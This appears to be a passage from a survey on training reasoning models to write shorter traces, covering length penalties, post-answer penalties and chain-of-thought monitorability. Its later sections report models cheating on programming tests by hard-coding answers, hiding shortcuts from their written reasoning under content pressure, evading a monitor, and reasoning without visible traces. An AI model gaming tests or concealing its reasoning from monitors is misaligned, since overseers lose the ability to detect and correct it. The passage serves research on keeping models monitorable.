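Chen and colleagues' method, QLPO, leaves the reward unchanged. It generates 16 responses to a problem and trains on eight of them, keeping the proportion of right and wrong answers the same but preferring short correct answers and long wrong ones. If half the responses are correct, it might keep three short correct answers and one long one, along with three long wrong answers and one short one. Every correct answer it keeps still has a positive advantage, so the sign reversal in the earlier example can't happen. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model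 scored 57.9% with about 9,200 tokens after training with QLPO, compared with 57.1% and 12,200 tokens with ordinary GRPO. However, QLPO needs twice as many rollouts for each update.

The more successful rewards mostly avoid length terms for wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes that earlier work on a method called Short-RL also found training more stable when only correct answers were penalized for length, but that nobody had explained why. The example of four wrong answers under Kimi k1.5's formula suggests part of the reason, because when a model can't solve a problem, a length term teaches it only to write shorter answers.

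### Length training in laboratories' models

Moonshot also used its length penalty to shorten the reasoning of a trained model. After the main reinforcement learning run, it selected a version of Kimi k1.5 with a good balance of accuracy and length, then trained it further with the penalty and a much lower cap on rollout length, a step *Kimi k1.5* calls "long2short". Moonshot also tried fine-tuning on the shortest correct response out of eight, and averaging the parameters of a long-reasoning model with those of a short-reasoning one. The resulting short-reasoning model scored 94.6% on MATH-500, close to the long-reasoning model's 96.2%, but 60.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.5%.

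DAPO, the GRPO variant that Alibaba's Qwen team used in several of its experiments, penalizes length more mildly. As Li and colleagues describe it, a response loses nothing until it comes within a set margin of the length limit, and the penalty then grows steadily to −1. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a margin of 4,000, a response of 12,000 tokens loses nothing and one of 14,000 loses 0.5. This discourages responses that come close to the limit without pushing the model to shorten the rest.

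The South Korean company Naver adopted L1's method for its HyperCLOVA X THINK model. Naver trained the model to plan for a user's reasoning budget, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3 relies on software to stop the reasoning when it reaches the budget. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), training began with about 300 steps of the exact-length reward, to teach the model to control the length of its reasoning. About 100 steps of the maximum-length reward followed, to shorten the reasoning where possible.

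Naver made one change to the recipe, using only five token budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384, so that the model would learn faster. L1 had drawn its targets at random from between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The Laser experiments support Naver's choice. When Liu and colleagues trained with L1-Max in a 16,384-token window, rewards fluctuated widely, and they attributed this to having too few training examples near any one target.

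## Mid-2025 to 2026: penalties on particular kinds of reasoning

A length penalty counts tokens regardless of what they do. In a correct trace of 1,000 tokens, for example, the model might check a sum at token 250 and fix an error, reach its answer at token 400, and spend the remaining 600 tokens confirming that answer five times. The penalty per token is the same for the check that caught the error as for the fifth confirmation. From mid-2025, several groups tried to locate the wasteful passages and penalize only those.

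### LC-R1: training on a trimmed trace

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much of a trace comes after the model first reaches the correct answer. Across five math benchmarks, this share was about 35% for DeepSeek-R1 and 43% for Qwen3-32B. They call this part "invalid thinking", and their method, LC-R1, removes it before each training update.

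To shorten the traces, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 5,000 examples in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked where the correct answer first appears. Given a problem, its answer and a trace, the small model copies the trace up to the sentence where the answer first appears. It did this correctly on 98 of 100 test samples. The training software then attaches the reasoning model's written solution and trains on the result. In the imagined trace, this removes the last 600 tokens and puts the end-of-thinking marker after token 400.

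LC-R1 gives correct responses two extra rewards:

$$r_{\text{length}} = 1 - \frac{L'_i}{\max_j L'_j} \qquad r_{\text{compress}} = 1 - \frac{T'_i}{T_i}$$

$L'_i$ is the length of the trimmed response, which the length reward compares with the longest trimmed correct response to the same problem. $T_i$ and $T'_i$ are the lengths of the trace before and after trimming. The compress reward applies only to the end-of-thinking marker. Here it is 1 − 400/1,000, or 0.6, so the model gets extra reward for stopping right after the answer. If the final answer is correct but the trace never reached it, the marker gets −1, to discourage stopping too soon. The length reward is still based on token count, so LC-R1 also pushes the model to shorten the 400 tokens it needed.

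Cheng and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks. The larger model used 46% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1.8% relative to the original. The smaller one used 52% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2.1%. On GSM8K, the larger model's responses shrank from 1,842 tokens to 450, and its accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 88.1%. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, later tested LC-R1 on four math benchmarks and found a similar tradeoff, with 38% fewer tokens and a drop in average accuracy from 69.3% to 68.6%.

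Simply fine-tuning the larger model on trimmed traces worked much less well. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 39.8% and responses became longer.

Cheng and colleagues also sampled 256 responses to each AIME 2025 problem. When allowed up to 128 attempts, the trained models solved about as many problems as the originals. This suggests the training didn't remove any mathematical ability, but allowing so many attempts is a poor way to test whether the lost checks mattered, because a slip in one attempt makes little difference when the model has 127 others.

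### APR: a charge for text after the answer settles

Models also keep confirming wrong answers. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the text after it first stated its final answer made up 39.8% of its correct traces and 42.5% of its incorrect ones. They therefore divide each trace at the sentence where the model's own final answer first appears, instead of using the answer key. They call that sentence the reasoning anchor, and everything after it the answer-stable tail.

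A set of rules finds the anchor. A sentence qualifies if it contains an expression equal to the final answer and either includes a concluding word, such as "therefore", or comes just before a sentence with a checking phrase, such as "wait" or "double-check". The earliest qualifying sentence is the anchor. If no sentence qualifies, the software assumes there is no tail. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 - \beta L_{\text{tail}})$$

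where $L_{\text{tail}}$ is the length of the tail in tokens. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.0002 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0005 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The table applies the lower value to the imagined trace and three edited versions, alongside a penalty of the same size on every token. All four versions are assumed to reach the correct answer.

| Version of the trace | Count-based charge | APR charge |
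|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens to the answer, 600 after | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 400 to the answer, 300 after | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 100 to the answer, 600 after | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 400 to the answer, none after | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Both penalties give the model the same incentive to shorten the tail, but the count-based penalty also encourages it to skip 300 tokens of derivation.

APR is less precise in training than it appears in the table, because the resulting advantage still applies to every token, including the 400 that led to the answer.

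APR doesn't penalize a check that corrects the final answer, because the anchor moves to the corrected answer. But the model can't predict which checks will find an error. At $\beta = 0.0002$, a 200-token check that finds nothing incurs a penalty of 0.04, so checking raises the expected reward only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one more than about 4% of the time. At $\beta = 0.0005$, the threshold is about 10%. Kang and colleagues had found rates below 2% in most cases, so training with APR should lead a model to drop most checks on finished answers, including some that would have fixed a mistake.

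Losing those checks probably lowers accuracy slightly. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's first complete answer matched its final one 95.78% of the time, so later corrections could account for at most about 4 points of its accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell by almost that much.

APR's reported results look better than this, but much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from responses finishing within the token limit. The smaller model used 53% fewer tokens, and its average over five math benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. The larger one used 57% fewer, and its average rose from 55.2% to 61.6%. But Chang and colleagues limited every response to 8,192 tokens, which lowered the original models' scores when they ran out of tokens before finishing. On four benchmarks, an average of 23.2% of the smaller model's unfinished traces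 already contained the correct answer. Training raised that model's AIME 2024 score from 19.2% to 29.0%, but Liu and colleagues had measured 28.9% for the original with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Some of the shortening also came from a length penalty. Chang and colleagues trained with DAPO, which penalizes responses that come close to the length limit. The smaller model needed 600 steps with ordinary GRPO to become as concise as it did in 50 steps with DAPO, and the researchers credit DAPO's length penalty for the difference.

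A model could get around the rules by finishing its checks before stating its answer, since the tail begins only when the answer appears. Measured by the same rules, the smaller model's tail shrank from about 40% of the trace to 14%, which could mean either less checking or later answers. The AIME 2024 lengths suggest less checking. In traces that finished, the part before the answer stayed at roughly 2,850 tokens, while the tail fell from about 1,400 to 340. If the model had moved its checks before the answer, the first part should have grown.

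The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to find the anchor. It picked exactly the right sentence in only 66.4% of 500 test traces, though most of its misses were close. Models trained with the rules were slightly more accurate, particularly on AIME 2024, so the final versions use them.

### Counting reflective words

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalize reflection wherever it occurs. They had counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in two DeepSeek distilled models' responses to AIME problems. Wrong responses contained more of these words than correct ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose. They concluded that too much reflection keeps a model searching unproductively, although hard problems could also cause both the reflection and the errors.

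Their reward extends Arora and Zanette's length penalty:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\big(1 - \alpha_1 f(W) - \alpha_2 f(L)\big)$$

$W$ is the number of reflective words and $L$ is the number of tokens. As in the original penalty, the function $f$ compares a response with other correct responses, and it equals 0.5 for an average one. The reflection weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 reflective words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. The length weight is 0.2 minus $\alpha_1$. For example, if a correct response has average length but contains 100 reflective words, one standard deviation above the mean, $f$ is 0.73 for reflection and 0.5 for length. The response earns 1 − 0.15 × 0.73 − 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a response that is average on both measures.

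With this reward, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model used 53% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points across five math benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model used 35% fewer tokens and gained 2.7 points. Although Yu and colleagues trained it only on math, it also used 41% fewer tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and its score rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 gained 2.0 points on average, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 48.5% to 44.6%.

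Counting words brings back the problem that targeted penalties were meant to solve. In the imagined trace, a "wait" at token 250 that introduces the useful check counts as much as one at token 900. A model can also keep the habit without using the words, as Qwen3-32B did when software banned "wait". That would make its traces harder to monitor and save few tokens, though the length term provides some incentive to cut the checks themselves.

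### Asking a model to judge conciseness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, used a reward model's judgment instead of a length count after seeing length penalties cause responses to collapse. With the cosine reward, Llama-3.1-8B's responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 9.5%, compared with 15.9% under ordinary GRPO.

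To train a judge, they had one large Qwen model write a concise and a redundant version of each solution, and had another score every version from 0.1 to 1. They kept the concise versions that scored high and the redundant versions that scored low, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the scores. The scoring instructions list "additional confirmation or verification" as a reason for a low score, so the judge learns to give checking a lower score even when the solution needed it.

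The reward gives a wrong answer nothing, however concise it is:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\Big(1 + \alpha\, c\,\big(e^{-t/T} + e^{p}\big)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the conciseness score, $t$ is the current training step out of $T$, and $p$ is the share of correct attempts at the problem. Conciseness therefore matters more early in training and on easy problems. Halfway through training, with $\alpha = 1$ and half the attempts correct, a correct answer receives a reward of about 3.0 if its conciseness score is 0.9 and 1.7 if it is 0.3.

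Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reward shortened Qwen2.5-7B's responses by 20% and raised its average accuracy from 39.3% to 42.5%. The gain came entirely from two of the five benchmarks. The model solved 22 of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions instead of 17, and its GPQA Diamond score rose from 29.8% to 36.9%. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 78.2% to 76.0%. The model's responses averaged only about 600 to 750 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long traces of reasoning models.

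Multiplying the outcome reward by the conciseness score clearly helped. When Wang and colleagues added the two instead, accuracy on their validation problems dropped by 9.8%. But they didn't test the same formula with an ordinary token count in place of the judge's score, so the improvement over earlier length penalties may come more from the formula than from the judge.

### Passage-level and count-based penalties compared

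Tan and colleagues' method, DEPO, acts directly on the tokens after the answer. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model finds the first sentence that gives the correct answer. On MATH-500, it found the right sentence in 93.9% of the correct responses it had recognized. Software then counts the signs of rechecking or changing approach in the rest of the trace, $K$, and multiplies the advantage of every token there by

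$$1 - 0.5\,\big(1 - e^{-0.5K}\big)$$

With five confirmations, the last 600 tokens of the imagined trace get 54% of the usual advantage. They get some credit because the answer was correct, but a trace that stops right after the answer gets full credit for stopping. DEPO also includes a length penalty.

Three of these projects tested the length term and the targeted term separately, so they give the fairest comparison of the two approaches. The table shows accuracy as the change in percentage points from the original model, averaged over each project's benchmarks.

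| Method and model size | Length term alone | Targeted term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-R1, 7B | +0.1, 27% fewer tokens | −1.1, 25% fewer | −1.4, 46% fewer |
| LC-R1, 1.5B | −0.4, 38% fewer | −1.3, 48% fewer | −0.8, 52% fewer |
| DEPO, 7B | −0.4, 35% fewer | +1.0, 32% fewer | +1.8, 39% fewer |
| Yu and colleagues' method, 1.5B | +1.4, 58% fewer | +5.6, 30% fewer | +5.8, 53% fewer |

Accuracy was higher with the targeted term in DEPO and in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but higher with the length term in LC-R1. Most of the differences are a point or two, and the largest is hard to interpret because the length-only model also shortened its responses almost twice as much. DEPO provides good evidence that targeting changes what remains in the trace. With the targeted term alone, responses were slightly longer but had an average of 3.4 redundant steps after the answer, compared with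 4.8 with the length term alone.

A well-tuned length penalty can match or beat the targeted methods. In Chang and colleagues' own tests, NVIDIA's DLER models, trained with truncation as the only length penalty, were about as concise as the APR models and scored about 3 points higher at both sizes. Text after the answer made up 23% of the smaller DLER model's traces, compared with 14% for APR. The extra checking may have helped, but DLER's training differed in too many other ways to tell from this comparison. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, Laser came close to their method, gaining 2.0 points with 34% fewer tokens.

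A simple count works so well partly because the outcome reward discourages a model from dropping checks it needs, since it then gets more answers wrong. Dropping a fifth confirmation doesn't affect accuracy. With either a simple count or a targeted penalty, this protection is weakest for checks that rarely find an error, because their benefit is hard to detect in a group of eight or 16 rollouts.

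The evidence for all these methods comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on math problems with a single checkable answer. Software can search a math trace for the sentence that states the answer, but a program or a long proof may have no such sentence. Testing a finished program is also a normal part of programming. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing on code and logic problems.

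### Which behaviors survive

Liu and colleagues tracked the mix of behaviors while training a model with Laser-DE, a variant of their count-based reward that also encourages longer attempts when the answer is wrong. At intervals during training, they used GPT-4.1-mini to label the behaviors in 480 responses to AIME 2024 problems from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, then calculated each behavior's share of the total.

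Backtracking fell from more than 30% of the total to just above 10%. The shares of verification and enumeration stayed about the same, and subgoal setting rose slightly. A penalty based only on length can therefore remove some kinds of reasoning much more than others.

Verification can keep a stable share of the labeled behaviors even if the model checks its work less often. Suppose a response contains 20 labeled behaviors, including six backtracks and four checks. If training cuts this to ten behaviors, including one backtrack and two checks, verification still makes up 20% of the total, but the model checks half as often. Liu and colleagues don't report the absolute numbers, but responses became much shorter during training, so the number of checks may well have fallen too.

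Liu and colleagues also measured how often seven reflective words, including "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", appeared relative to the number of tokens. The words became less frequent as responses shrank, so the model was cutting reflective language faster than the rest of its text. Later in training, the words became more frequent again while responses stayed short. The researchers think this shows that the model had learned to reflect more efficiently, but they didn't test whether the later reflections corrected more mistakes.

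## 2025 and 2026: what a trace still shows after training

Liu and colleagues used the words a model wrote to judge how it reflects, as did most researchers who designed rewards for reasoning. This approach assumes that a word like "wait" corresponds to something in the model's computation, and that training on the text doesn't break the correspondence. To check, researchers have looked at what happens inside a model before it backtracks and tested how much an observer can learn from traces after different kinds of training.

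### Uncertainty around reflective sentences

*Understanding Aha Moments* measured how confident models were in each sentence they wrote by averaging the probabilities of its tokens. The researchers tested DeepSeek's distilled models and their non-reasoning counterparts on Countdown puzzles and on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the player works out who is lying. Sentences like "Is that possible?" tended to have low averages, while sentences that restated facts from the puzzle had high ones.

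This fits the idea that models reflect when they are unsure, but sentence length could explain some of it. In one set of puzzles, the least probable sentence from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was "Hmm.", at about 5%. The first word of a sentence is usually hard to predict, and a one-word sentence has no easier words to raise its average probability.

The researchers also scored the model's choice of words at the start of each sentence:

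$$\text{RASM} = \log\frac{P_A + \epsilon}{P_R + \epsilon}$$

$P_A$ is the total probability of conversational openings such as "wait", $P_R$ is the total for plainer ones such as "calculate", and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $P_A$ is 30% and $P_R$ is 10%, the score is about 1.1. As the puzzles got harder, the distilled models' average score rose above zero, while the other models' average stayed below zero. But the distilled models had learned their conversational voice from R1's traces, so they may also have learned from R1 to use it more on hard problems.

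The paper's claims about the models' internal workings are weaker. The researchers tested whether puzzles of similar difficulty had similar activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. They scored the grouping from −1 to 1, where 1 means clearly separate groups. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.007 in an early layer to −0.045 in a late one. Scores this close to zero mean that the puzzles hardly grouped by difficulty in any layer. The researchers still concluded that the model comes to treat easy problems as complex and hard ones as simple, which would help explain overthinking.

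### A signal that comes before "wait"

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than measuring them. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed the activations of DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o first marked where the model backtracked in 300 traces. The researchers averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each point, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over the full traces. The result is a steering vector, which software can add to the activations while the model writes.

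Adding this vector made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked better than random noise or a vector taken from the point where the backtracking began. Some of what leads to "wait" is therefore present in the model before it writes the word.

Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, and computed a second vector from its activations. This vector pointed in a similar direction to the first and made the distilled model backtrack about as much. Neither vector increased backtracking in the base model. The researchers conclude that the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning trained the model to use it. The second vector did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract than those words.

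The experiment measured the effect mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", so it could have missed backtracking that the base model expressed in other words. That seems unlikely to change the result, because Llama-3.1-8B was also the only listed model in which the February 2025 pilot study found no reflective phrases. A bigger limitation is that the direction is active in much of the model's ordinary text and sometimes absent when the model backtracks, so it can't show whether a particular "wait" marks real backtracking. The experiment also covered only one reasoning model.

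### What training adds to a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with their base models. They grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories based on their activations, and had a language model name each category from examples. They then trained a steering vector for each category to push the base model toward that kind of reasoning.

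They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes and the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two predict different next tokens, software checks which category is most active in the reasoning model and steers the base model toward it. The table shows results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. The last column gives the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed.

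| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three math benchmarks, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8% for the four distilled models. The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average when QwQ-32B is included. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the hybrids for the reinforcement learning models. When the researchers chose categories at random in two of these hybrids, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

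Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. This supports the view that R1-Zero's training made existing reflection more common and better timed. It also agrees with Ward's experiment on the distilled Llama model, in which steering failed to make the base model backtrack. The hybrid for that distilled model closed essentially none of the gap.

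But the hybrid uses a trained reasoning model at every token, and the steering vectors were trained to reproduce that model's choices. All four models in the reinforcement learning group also started from Qwen2.5, a family that showed the useful behaviors before that training. Reinforcement learning on a base model without those behaviors might give a different result. The distilled models differ from their base models in voice as well as in reasoning, so the steering has more to change. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could reflect a limitation of their method.

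These three studies mostly investigate behaviors that people had already found by reading traces. None of them produced a new way to train models, and Venhoff and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool.

### Penalizing what a trace says

A trace may reflect some of the model's computation and still leave out what an observer most needs to know. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a trace what a model is doing and why. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring traces for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that this advantage may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

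One such decision is whether to put pressure on a trace's content or only on its length. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, and its trace includes the sentence "I'll just hard-code these." If training penalizes that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the task properly or by cheating without writing the sentence. A length penalty doesn't specifically reward hiding the cheating, but the model may still drop the sentence if the answer doesn't depend on it.

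Google accidentally applied content pressure in a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts acted on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

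Anyone counting words in these traces would have thought the model was cheating much less. If cheating actually rose by 26%, as the associated features did, then silent cheating roughly quadrupled, from 11 of every 100 cheating solutions at the start to 46 of every 126 at the end.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning, and the amount of language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although Google analyzed existing runs instead of designing an experiment. The traces also remained somewhat useful, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training.

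Some rewards that developers have used on purpose also put pressure on the content of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning for harmlessness, though it had not scored the content of R1-Zero's. Yu and colleagues penalized reflective words. Omitting "wait" hides much less than omitting an admission of cheating, but it can still make a change of mind harder to spot.

### What length penalties leave out

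Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested length pressure directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three reasoning models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using each of three methods: a hard cap on rollout length, L1's target lengths, and Kimi k1.5's length reward. They tested L1 at three budgets, which gave 15 combinations of model and training setup.

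They first measured faithfulness, or how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, the observer sees the model's diagnosis of one patient, with or without the trace, and predicts its diagnosis of a similar patient. The score is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{none}}}{1 - a_{\text{none}}}$$

where $a_{\text{trace}}$ and $a_{\text{none}}$ are the observer's accuracy with and without the trace. If the trace raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, it provides 30% of the possible gain.

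The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but much shorter traces weren't always less useful. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B-Think's traces by about 70% and cut the gain from 38.4% to about 21%, while Kimi k1.5's reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently when asked the same question again. Changes in the gain correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and at 0.46 with changes in length. Before training, Olmo3-7B-Think predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else. After training with L1, at the middle budget, it also predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably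 followed that factor. A trace may therefore explain one answer accurately without helping a reader predict the model's next answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested whether traces reveal outside influence. They added information about what a user wanted to hear, or a sentence claiming that most doctors favored a particular wrong diagnosis. When this changed the model's answer, another model tried to detect the influence from the trace alone. The length training mostly preserved monitorability, which got worse only when the traces were far shorter than the original model's. The researchers note that a model may need only a sentence to admit an influence but thousands of tokens to explain a complex diagnosis.

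This is reassuring, but the models had trained only on contest math, where there were no such influences to mention. The length penalty therefore never acted directly on sentences that mention them. Training on tasks where such sentences do appear could remove more of them.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found a small loss in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it with a length penalty for 200 steps, and its average trace on GPQA Diamond shrank from 71 sentences to 24. A judging model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on both how completely it covered the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems.

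By this measure, a reader loses little when the trace is two-thirds shorter. However, the judge can only assess whether the reasoning looks complete, not whether the model used it. Anwar and colleagues also looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of such passages was 29.0% before the penalty and 26.4% after, a difference well within the margin of error. That share should have risen if the penalty had removed only padding, so the penalty seems to have cut useful passages as well.

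### Training traces to be more informative

Anwar and colleagues also tried to restore what training had removed, by rewarding traces that carry information about the output. For each prompt, the model produces several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{\text{mean}(p_{i,1}, \dots, p_{i,n})}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the model's probability of output $i$ given trace $k$, $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens and $n$ is the number of traces. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero, because an observer learns nothing extra about the answer from its trace.

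The method focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalizes changes to which outputs follow a given trace, to discourage the model from developing a private code. Applied to the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings.

The researchers also used the method on a model that had learned to hide cheating. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor, and chose a version that cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor caught only 1.4% of this cheating. Rewarding the model for longer traces raised their average length from 53 to 233 tokens, but the monitor still caught only 3.9%. The information reward produced traces of about the same length as the longer ones, and the monitor caught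 37.4% of the cheating. The model also cheated less, on 26.6% of problems.

After length training, by contrast, rewarding longer traces worked nearly as well as the information reward. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of pressure damage traces in different ways. Under a length penalty, a model leaves things out, and writing more can restore them, but a model that has learned to hide something can write more without revealing it.

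In another test, monitors read partial traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and predicted whether it would answer a harmful request unsafely. The information reward shortened the average trace from 482 tokens to 429, and one monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe outcomes, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Rewarding length instead increased the average trace to 499 tokens and lowered the same monitor's accuracy to 58.6%.

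A shorter trace can therefore be clearer as well as quicker to read. QwQ-32B-Preview used 901 tokens to answer 2 + 3, and the tokens after the first 39 added little for a reader. But an ordinary length penalty also rewards a model for leaving out information that a reader needs, if the model can reach the answer without it.

The information reward also acts on the trace, so it is a form of content pressure. Anwar and colleagues think it is safer than a penalty for bad behavior because it doesn't target a specific behavior that the model could hide, or give the model feedback from a monitor it could learn to evade. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

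### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Leaving traces alone doesn't guarantee that they stay informative, because a model may not need to write its reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without a trace, and how well they can control what their traces show when instructed to. Base models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a trace, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

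OpenAI's earlier results on control were more encouraging. In March 2026, it reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces, and got worse with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and with longer reasoning. The November finding suggests that this depends on how developers train the model. Models that can hide their reasoning also don't necessarily do so. Anwar and colleagues note that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed.

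In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. It reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening, and that recent models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning.

This makes it harder to apply the results on length penalties to the strongest models. A small model trained with a length penalty usually has to write its steps down or lose accuracy on hard problems. A model that can do more of the work without writing it down could shorten its trace and keep its accuracy, so neither the trace nor the benchmark scores would show that steps were missing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results can't rule this out.
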